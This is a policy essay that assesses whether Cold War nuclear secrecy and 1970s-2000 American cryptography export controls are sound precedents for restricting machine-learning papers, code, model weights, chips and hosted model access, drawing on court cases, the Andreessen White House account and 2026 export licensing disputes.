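# Nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls as guides to restricting machine learning: where the comparisons fail

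## The two precedents and what could be restricted in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers derive the rules for a task from examples instead of having engineers write them. It underlies speech recognition, machine translation, spam filters and chatbots. Criminals and hostile governments can also use these techniques, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). For that reason, some researchers and officials want governments to restrict parts of the field, for instance by keeping certain findings secret or limiting who may buy the chips that run the largest systems.

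Two American precedents recur in the debate over restricting machine learning. After 1945 Congress placed nearly all knowledge of atomic energy under secrecy. From the 1970s to 2000 the federal government tried to control cryptography, the science of codes, as it spread from intelligence agencies to universities and businesses. The nuclear comparison has its own scholarly literature, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons. The two cases differed considerably in their legal mechanisms and in what officials tried to restrict.

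### Atomic energy: a whole subject made secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked under Army secrecy, and when the war ended Congress had to decide how much of it to keep. Senator McMahon's first draft of a law, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable way to separate the two, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, and the law they passed in August 1946 restricted both.

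In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress created a category called restricted data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb), and using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 added weapon design and otherwise changed the definition little.

Under the ordinary American system, which rests on presidential orders, a fact becomes secret when an authorised official decides that it meets certain criteria. Restricted data needs no such decision, because information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists ("born classified" is the usual phrase), whoever produces it. A physicist with no government ties may legally work out a new way to enrich uranium, but may not tell anyone who lacks a clearance and, according to Quist,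 could lose the right to keep the notes. The Department of Energy, which now administers the restricted data rules, added a safeguard in 1998 by allowing only its Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is restricted data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information on a process that separates isotopes with lasers.

Access to restricted data depended on clearance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation investigated a candidate's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that Congress had put in charge of the field, then had to find that access would not endanger the common defence. After 1954 the Commission issued a Q clearance for all classified data and an L clearance for the lower level called Confidential. Companies wanted to build power reactors, so from April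 1955 the Commission also issued access permits that let firms study restricted data on civil uses. A person who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. One who intended the injury could face death if the jury recommended it.

Since everything in the field starts out secret, the rules for declassification determine how much of it scientists may discuss openly. In 1946 the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence, which Quist calls a severe test. In 1954 Congress replaced this test with "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger for the sake of scientific and industrial progress, and told the Commission to review its holdings continuously. It also let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly move data on the military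 use of weapons, as distinct from their design, into a class that came to be called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can read it with an ordinary military clearance.

The 1946 Act controlled materials as well as information, so a person who learned how a bomb works still had no lawful way to get the material for one. The Commission owned all fissile material in the country and every plant that could make it, except small research facilities. Nobody could transfer more than trivial amounts of mined uranium or thorium without a licence. The Commission could distribute fissile material for research and medicine, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb, and it had to recall the material from anyone who misused it.

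### Cryptography: three borrowed instruments

Congress never created a restricted data category for cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had to rely on persuasion and on laws written for other purposes. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the agency was concerned that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not easily break, show them the weaknesses of the codes they already had, and endanger American codes that stay in service for decades.

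One instrument was the secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Congress authorised these orders in peacetime through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and the rules are now in the U.S. Code under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. When an application looks sensitive, the Commissioner of Patents shows it to the defence agencies. If the head of one of them believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue the order and withhold the patent, even if the government has no property interest in the invention. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found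 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and that inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in 1978 for an encryption device. It warned that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles. The government rescinded the order that June after public protest. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. None of the 356 went to a private inventor. The US patent office describes three types of order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The largest group of the 2024 orders, 145, were of the mildest type, which lets applicants use the technical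 data widely as long as they make no disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export.

The NSA also sought to read research papers before publication. A study group of academics and university administrators, with the NSA's general counsel among its members, rejected the compulsory system that the agency favoured and proposed a voluntary one. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could propose changes, deletions or a delay. Authors who disagreed could go to a five-member review committee, but they could ignore its advice too. By 1982, Wallerstein reports, about 46 papers had gone through this procedure and the agency had raised national security concerns about two. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much academic research, had more control over its own grantees. One of its cryptography grants required the grantee to submit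 potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them.

The remaining instrument, export control, had the widest reach. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department's list of munitions included cryptographic devices and software, so a programmer who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. Even a lecture might count as an export. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members risked prosecution if they presented cryptography papers at a symposium. The institute went ahead, the government did nothing, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had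 been behind the letter. A presidential order later set terms for encryption products that moved from the munitions list to the more lenient Commerce Control List, and by 2000 the government had given up most of its controls on civilian encryption.

Each of these controls applies only when someone takes a particular step. An inventor who files no patent application cannot receive a secrecy order, and an author could decline the NSA's invitation. The restricted data rules for nuclear information, by contrast, applied whether or not anyone agreed to them.

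### How a machine-learning model is made

A modern model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, write the code that carries it out, and set the weights at random, so the output is nonsense at first. Training then adjusts the weights. For a language model, the program takes a passage of text, guesses the next word, and compares its guess with the actual one. It calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the guess, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next passage. After trillions of words, the guesses are good enough that the model can answer questions and write software. Developers usually add further training on examples of good answers and on attempts scored by people or other programs.

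The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight for each word of text (strictly, for each token, a word or piece of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. The finished weights, stored at two bytes each, fill about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Training is therefore expensive and hard to hide, but anyone who has the weights can copy them in an afternoon.

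Brundage and colleagues attribute the field's progress to better algorithms, standard software, larger datasets and commercial investment, as well as to growing computing power. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which researchers call an increase in algorithmic efficiency.

### Five things a government might restrict

A government that wanted to restrict machine learning would have to decide which part of this process to act on.

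Restrictions could apply to ideas and papers, whether published methods or unpublished ones that a laboratory has found to work. Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. The nuclear counterpart is restricted data, and the cryptographic counterparts are secrecy orders and the NSA's review of manuscripts. Manuscript review would be difficult at the scale of machine learning. Cryptography around 1980 had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and Wallerstein warned that most other fields lacked the features that had made review manageable.

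Code here means the programs that train and run a model. The obvious parallel is the export licensing of encryption software, which was also text that a programmer could print on paper or send over a network.

Model weights fit neither precedent well. Like fissile material, they are the expensive product of a large industrial process and give an ability to whoever holds them. Unlike fissile material, they can be copied, as encryption software can. But a competent programmer can rebuild an encryption program from a published description, while someone with a full description of a large model still has to pay to train it. A restriction on weights might require developers to guard them against theft, or forbid open-weight releases, in which a developer lets anyone download them.

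The nuclear comparison is most direct for chips and compute. Hatz finds several proposals that treat the supply chain for advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, a physical input that governments could track and withhold. The three cryptography instruments offer little guidance here because strong encryption ran on ordinary computers.

The last thing that could be restricted is access to a finished model that a company runs on its own machines. Users send requests over the internet and never hold the weights, so the company can check who they are, refuse some requests and cut off an account. Brundage and colleagues raised a similar idea, which they called "central access licensing models". The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which lent out fissile material in limited amounts and under conditions while continuing to own it. Cryptography again has no good equivalent,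 because buyers of encryption software received a working copy.

### Spillover cost

Any of these restrictions could harm research or uses it was not aimed at. Such harm is a spillover cost. Guards' wages and background checks are also costs of secrecy, but they are not spillover costs, because the government pays for them on purpose.

In the 1960s four American companies held permits for private research on the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to stop in the mid-to-late 1960s, and they did. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations as well as for bombs, so the halt also prevented any contribution the companies might have made to civil use.

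The cryptographic example is smaller. In the late 1970s, three engineers in Seattle applied for a patent on an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to market. The government imposed a secrecy order, which kept them from selling the device to people who only wanted private conversations. It lifted the order in October 1978, after the same protests that had led it to lift the one on Davida's device.

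### Four differences

Whether restrictions on machine learning would work as they did in these cases, or have equally serious drawbacks, depends on how similar the cases are. Four differences matter most.

When Congress wrote the 1946 Act, the details of bomb-making were still largely confined to government projects. Researchers, however, have already put the basic methods of machine learning, much of the code and the weights of many models on the open internet.

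Machine learning depends on chips rather than rare materials. Uranium has few uses outside the nuclear industry, whereas factories mass-produce chips for customers of every kind and improve them with each generation.

Machine learning also overlaps with statistics and ordinary software, since training a model relies largely on mathematics that statisticians and engineers use every day. McMahon's colleagues could not separate basic nuclear science from its applications, but they could at least tell nuclear physics from other subjects. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy often object that artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology used across most of the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms.

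Finally, private companies do the leading work in machine learning. In 1946 the US government owned the plants, the material and most of the secrets, and in the 1970s the NSA knew more about cryptography than anyone it wanted to restrict. A government that tried to restrict the most capable machine-learning models would be dealing with companies that own the weights, employ the experts and sell the product to the public.

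## The view that cryptography shows control of published knowledge fails

Opponents of restriction usually prefer the cryptographic precedent to the nuclear one, because in cryptography the government gave way. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that fought the export rules in court in the 1990s, along with advocates of open-source software and investors such as Marc Andreessen. They hold that a government cannot take back a method once it is public, and that trying to do so mostly burdens people who were never a threat.

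### From the 1977 letter to the rules of 2000

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Under the new scheme, anyone could encrypt a message with a key that the recipient had published, and only the recipient's private key could decrypt it. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version the next year. They offered through *Scientific American* to mail their paper to any reader who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands did.

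The 1977 letter warning engineers about export law arrived while this was happening. MIT stopped mailing the paper while its lawyers studied the rules, then resumed. At the symposium, Hellman presented his students' results himself because Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could defend the students. The warning caused the researchers some delay and anxiety, but the results still came out.

Public protest soon ended the 1978 secrecy orders against George Davida and Carl Nicolai, one of the Seattle engineers behind the voice scrambler. The voluntary review scheme of the early 1980s caused less friction, but it had no influence over anyone abroad.

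By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to programs. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let people protect their email with strong public-key encryption on ordinary personal computers. He gave it away, others put it on the internet, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

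Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's complete source code (the program text that programmers write) as a book. The government did not require a licence for printed matter, so a reader abroad could legally buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version, which ran to thousands of pages. The State Department had already distinguished between print and electronic copies in 1994, when it told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk holding the listings printed in it.

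The Clinton administration also tried to steer the market towards encryption it could decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed encryption device for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each kept half of it. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, recover the conversation key and listen.

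In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the agencies' keys would not open it. Blaze's finding was embarrassing, but the chip was also hard to sell, because few customers wanted a telephone to which the government held the keys. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. The government dropped the plan within a few years.

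The court cases came last. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's backing. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts very rarely allow. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow, covering source code that cryptographers use to exchange ideas, and they did not hold that all software is expressive.

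Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but not the programs in electronic form. He lost in the trial court, which regarded source code as mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

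In January 2000 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let companies sell encryption of any strength to most buyers abroad after a single technical review, and to let anyone post source code publicly as long as they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit had withdrawn the Bernstein opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the rehearing never took place. EFF won the argument in two appeals courts, but neither ruling led to a binding order against the controls.

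### What opponents of restriction infer

This view rests on three facts. The knowledge was public, so after 1976 a secrecy order could suppress one inventor's device but not the principle that other inventors were working from. Copying was free, so a single leak was enough to spread a program widely. American export law did not bind researchers abroad, and from 1992 PGP itself used a cipher designed in Zurich. Anyone willing to break the law, or living outside its reach, could therefore have strong encryption. The rules mainly restricted American companies, a student and a law professor, who asked for permission because they meant to obey.

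Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give a similar account in *Sovereign by necessity*, an article on national access to AI. They write that controls on cryptography failed as knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software and as industry pressure grew. They add that engineers who know how to build advanced systems can emigrate, and that controls on those systems weaken as they do.

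The inference carries over most directly to open-weight models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, never mentions cryptography but relies on the same premises. Stout argues that model weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already available worldwide, so a ban would deny little to Chinese laboratories while burdening researchers and defenders elsewhere and protecting a few American firms from competition. Stout also doubts that the government has the legal means to impose a ban. Export regulations generally exempt freely published software, and the emergency powers statute that a president might use instead has an exception for informational materials. Courts relied on that exception when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

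Software companies made a related argument in July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that an association writing for 179 founders and member companies asked officials to tie safeguards to a model's capability, users and deployment, not to its publication. Two days later, a coalition that included Microsoft, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Companies had likewise said in the 1990s that export rules kept good security from the people who needed it.

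Stout objects to restricting files that people already have, but not to all control over access. He wants companies that serve models over the internet to watch for fraudulent accounts and suspicious patterns of use.

### EFF and the June 2026 controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. EFF opposed the requirement with the argument it had made for Bernstein. It wrote that courts in the encryption cases recognised that software conveys ideas and technical knowledge, and that the government had gone too far in stopping private developers from sharing improvements in computer security. EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns.

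EFF also argued that the controls would not make anyone safer. Other models have similar abilities to find flaws in software, yet the government subjected those only to voluntary testing. Security teams also lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did. EFF suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing some military and surveillance uses of its models. But it accepted that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited rules if they were "rational and evenhanded".

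The parallel with Bernstein is looser than EFF suggests. Bernstein wanted to publish a text he had written, and the government obstructed him. Anthropic had not published Mythos or Fable and did not propose to; it sold access to them on its own machines. A court following the Ninth Circuit panel's narrow ruling could protect a programmer who posts a training program without deciding whether a foreign customer has a right to a commercial service. EFF's free speech case is stronger for open-weight releases, although a file of several hundred billion numbers that no person can read is a less obvious means of exchanging ideas than Snuffle's source code.

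Encryption and machine-learning models also do harm differently. Encryption protects whoever uses it, and the government objected that this included criminals and foreign states. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair them or to break into someone else's computer. EFF answers that attackers will soon have such models anyway, and there is some evidence on this. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it broke through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of twenty. The testers had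 switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Foreign rivals were by then close enough to weaken the case for a control, but they had not caught up.

### Andreessen's account of a White House meeting

Andreessen reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. He co-founded Netscape, which weakened the encryption in the web browser it released abroad in the 1990s because of the export rules, and he now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In March 2024, he wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" (Fortune, 2024).

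In May 2024, Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz met officials at the White House. Two months later, when the pair endorsed Donald Trump, Andreessen said they had told the officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might lead to bans on kinds of mathematics. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), he said the reply, which he called "verbatim", was that the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era, and would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

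The story spread much further in December 2024, when Andreessen told it to the journalist Bari Weiss for The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The publication disclosed that he and his wife were small early investors in it. He said officials had told him that the government made entire branches of physics secret during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics beneath AI if it decided it had to. He said they had also told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government meant to work with only a few large companies.

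Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later appeared on the same podcast, and Weiss asked him about the claim that the administration wanted a few protected companies. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as answering, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had heard nothing of the kind. His account contradicts Andreessen's on the plan for the industry, but he was describing other meetings and did not address the remark about classifying mathematics.

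Horowitz supports the account of his partner, Andreessen, but gives different details. In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled saying that regulating models means regulating mathematics. An official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed the power to regulate mathematics but did not announce a plan to do so. The version Andreessen gave the *New York Times* in January 2025, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, is also conditional, with officials saying they would do it if they needed to. In July 2024, Andreessen had made it sound closer to a threat.

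No official has publicly confirmed the exchange. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside the meeting knew whom Andreessen had met or how they would recall it, that his firm had backed several AI companies, and that the administration's public measures were milder than what he described. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that in March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied "True" when a clip of the interview resurfaced. But Trump named Sacks as his adviser months after the meeting, and Sacks's reply is not another witness's account of it. Someone in the room probably drew a comparison with nuclear secrecy, since two participants remember one. The claim that the administration intended to classify AI mathematics has much weaker support.

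The official would also have overstated the government's powers. The ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the restricted data category covers private work only because Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act. Classifying a mathematician's independent results in machine learning would require a new law, which would face the First Amendment arguments that Bernstein and Junger raised.

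Andreessen says he told the officials that open-source AI is "just math and code on the internet". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected to the "just math" part in November 2024, and Fortune quotes him as asking, "Isn't your brain just math?" Anything can be described mathematically, including things that governments regulate without difficulty, so Andreessen's argument depends on the code being on the internet. The cryptography controls failed because the mathematics was already in print and worked on every computer.

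### Did the controls fail?

Whether the controls failed depends on what officials wanted from them. If they wanted to keep strong encryption away from every determined user abroad, they had lost by 1991, when PGP came out. But the NSA also had an interest in the much larger volume of traffic sent by people who never thought about encryption and used whatever came with their software. The export rules did affect that software. To sell a single product worldwide, a company had to weaken the encryption or leave it out. If it wanted to sell a strong version at home, it had to maintain two editions. Web browsers with strong encryption went on general sale abroad only around 2000, almost 25 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

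The controls do not account for all of that time. Most people had no internet connection before the mid-1990s, early computers ran public-key ciphers slowly, a patent on the MIT method lasted until September 2000, and PGP was hard for beginners to use. Nobody can say with confidence how much sooner strong encryption would have spread without the export rules. It is reasonable to infer that they delayed it in mass-market products by several years, and several more years of readable traffic would have been valuable to an intelligence agency. Stout, a critic of export controls, concedes that at best they "buy time".

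Some of the government's methods worked better than others. The government dropped its secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai within months, and Clipper failed in the market. Licensing, which acted on companies with products to sell, lasted until politicians and businesses decided that it cost too much. The precedent strongly supports the view that officials cannot recall a published idea, but gives weaker support to the view that they cannot slow the spread of products made from it.

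A second difficulty for the comparison is hardware. PGP ran on a 1991 home computer, so anyone who had the program could use it in full. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer, and running the model at a useful speed takes a group of specialised chips. Many smaller open-weight models run on a laptop, but they are not frontier models. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs a power supply of roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

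The hardware needed for a given level of ability does shrink with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the required compute about every eight months. At that rate, the same result takes roughly a twentieth of the compute after three years, even without better chips. They estimate that developers could spend a few million dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. The cryptographic precedent therefore fits older models better than new ones, and a government that hoped to restrict a particular ability by controlling compute would have a limited time to do so.

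## The view that nuclear control shows restriction can work

Much of what a country needs to know to build an atomic bomb became public between 1945 and 1979, yet only ten countries have ever built one. People who want stricter limits on AI conclude that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology even after the knowledge behind it becomes public, provided they control a physical ingredient that is hard to make. That ingredient was fissile material for the bomb, and these advocates expect it to be advanced chips for frontier models.

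Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both turn a scarce input into something powerful through a long, expensive process that outsiders can monitor. They credit controls on nuclear material with helping to keep the rate of proliferation low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members but five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI, like the bomb, needs a large and traceable industry. He warned that this would stop being true as chips and algorithms improve.

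### How much became public

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official history of the Manhattan Project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Smyth explained how fission works, described the project's methods for separating uranium isotopes, and said that reactors in Washington State produced plutonium. Any foreign government could now see which routes the Americans had thought worth building at full scale. Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation early in 1946.

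General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned the Smyth Report partly to protect other secrets. Thousands of scientists were about to go home, where reporters would question them, and the report set out what they could discuss. Smyth explained the physics but left out the metallurgy of plutonium and most of the engineering. He also didn't mention implosion, the method used at Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction.

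In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American weapons, set out to learn whether a country could design a bomb without those missing details. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, to design a bomb from public sources. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The physicists chose implosion because the gun design used at Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another, seemed too easy.

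When they needed to test something, they described the test in writing, and the laboratory's specialists calculated the result. By 1967, after roughly three person-years of work, they had a complete design. Reviewers told them it would probably have worked, with an explosive force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

The two men had advantages that a real country would lack. Experienced weapon designers supplied their test results, and nobody had to machine plutonium or cast explosives. Most importantly, the rules let them assume they already had the plutonium. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about fission bomb design was a weak barrier by the 1960s, but it did not test the other barriers.

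The government had guarded the design of the hydrogen bomb more closely. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, worked out the main idea from published articles, interviews and tours of weapon plants. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his account. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article contained restricted data. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

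The lawsuit drew attention to the subject. An investigator helping the defence found detailed weapon reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator. When a Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

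The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, so secrecy had not stopped any state with a large weapons programme. Morland's article was of little use to a country without such a programme, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs fissile material.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s, six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and most observers believed Israel also had nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its own, which leaves nine.

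Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, but he was describing what might happen without the test ban he was arguing for. Forecasts of this kind also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, and many of those did not want one. Sweden and Switzerland studied the idea and gave it up. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for a large arsenal, so a shortage of material cannot explain why it has no bomb.

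The absence of nuclear terrorism is better evidence that material control works. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both wanted nuclear weapons, and neither had an ally's protection or a treaty commitment to hold it back. Basic design information was in libraries, but neither group managed to get the fissile material. Miotti's observation that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is weaker evidence, because nuclear states may have held back out of fear of retaliation.

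### What secrecy achieved and what material control achieved

Discussions of "nuclear control" often credit secrecy and control of nuclear material jointly for the same success. The Soviet programme offers a rough way to separate their effects, because Soviet spies overcame the secrecy while the shortage of material remained.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so perfect secrecy at Los Alamos might have delayed the Soviet bomb by about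 that long.

Even after it had the design, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb, and it spent much of that time finding uranium and building a reactor to make plutonium. Its first production reactor started up only in 1948. Groves had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore and thought that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. But Soviet geologists and prisoners found and mined enough uranium in Central Asia and occupied eastern Europe. The shortage of material probably delayed the country longer than secrecy did, but it could not stop a superpower determined to have the bomb.

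Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on catastrophic risks, studied this history for lessons about AI in 2022. According to Hatz's summary, Ord rejects plans to leave safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Such plans assume that the leading project will have time to spare. Ord argues that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. His argument is a reason not to rely on secrecy for a long lead, but it has much less bearing on controls on chips.

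Secrecy mattered more for the methods of making fissile material than for the design of the bomb. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch supplier to the European uranium enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs home with him. Pakistan built its bomb programme around them, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak helped countries to make the material that other governments were trying to keep from them. Controlling material therefore depends partly on keeping production methods secret, even if the bomb's design is well known.

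Sastry and colleagues cite R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to support the point that a country with information about weapon design often still cannot build a weapon. But Kemp's 2014 study gives less support to the case for material control. He examined centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and concluded that most had succeeded with small teams and little foreign help. If he is right, many states without the bomb could have made the material for one, and proliferation has been slow mainly because they chose not to.

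Governments also loosened secrecy about civil nuclear technology while building up controls on nuclear materials. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, they released a great deal of information about reactors and about extracting plutonium from used fuel. Two years later they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities. This openness helped India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But the number of nuclear states still grew slowly in the decades after Geneva, so it is hard to give secrecy most of the credit.

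### Baker's case for inspection

Baker's argument concerns whether countries that signed a treaty on AI could check that the others were complying. It does not depend on secrecy, since inspection requires states to reveal things. Baker, then at Stanford, reviewed how inspectors had verified three kinds of nuclear treaty and what they had missed. No state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though seven members pursued them. One of the seven, North Korea, announced its withdrawal before it had a bomb.

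Under the standard inspection agreements, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant amount from a facility under these agreements. But the agreements were not designed to find secret facilities, and inspectors missed those that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. Iraq's programme came to light only after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed to Additional Protocols, which gave the IAEA wider powers to visit undeclared sites. The evidence that these powers work is encouraging but comes from a single case. Iran is the only state Baker knows of that pursued a weapons programme while such a protocol applied, and inspectors did detect undeclared activity there.

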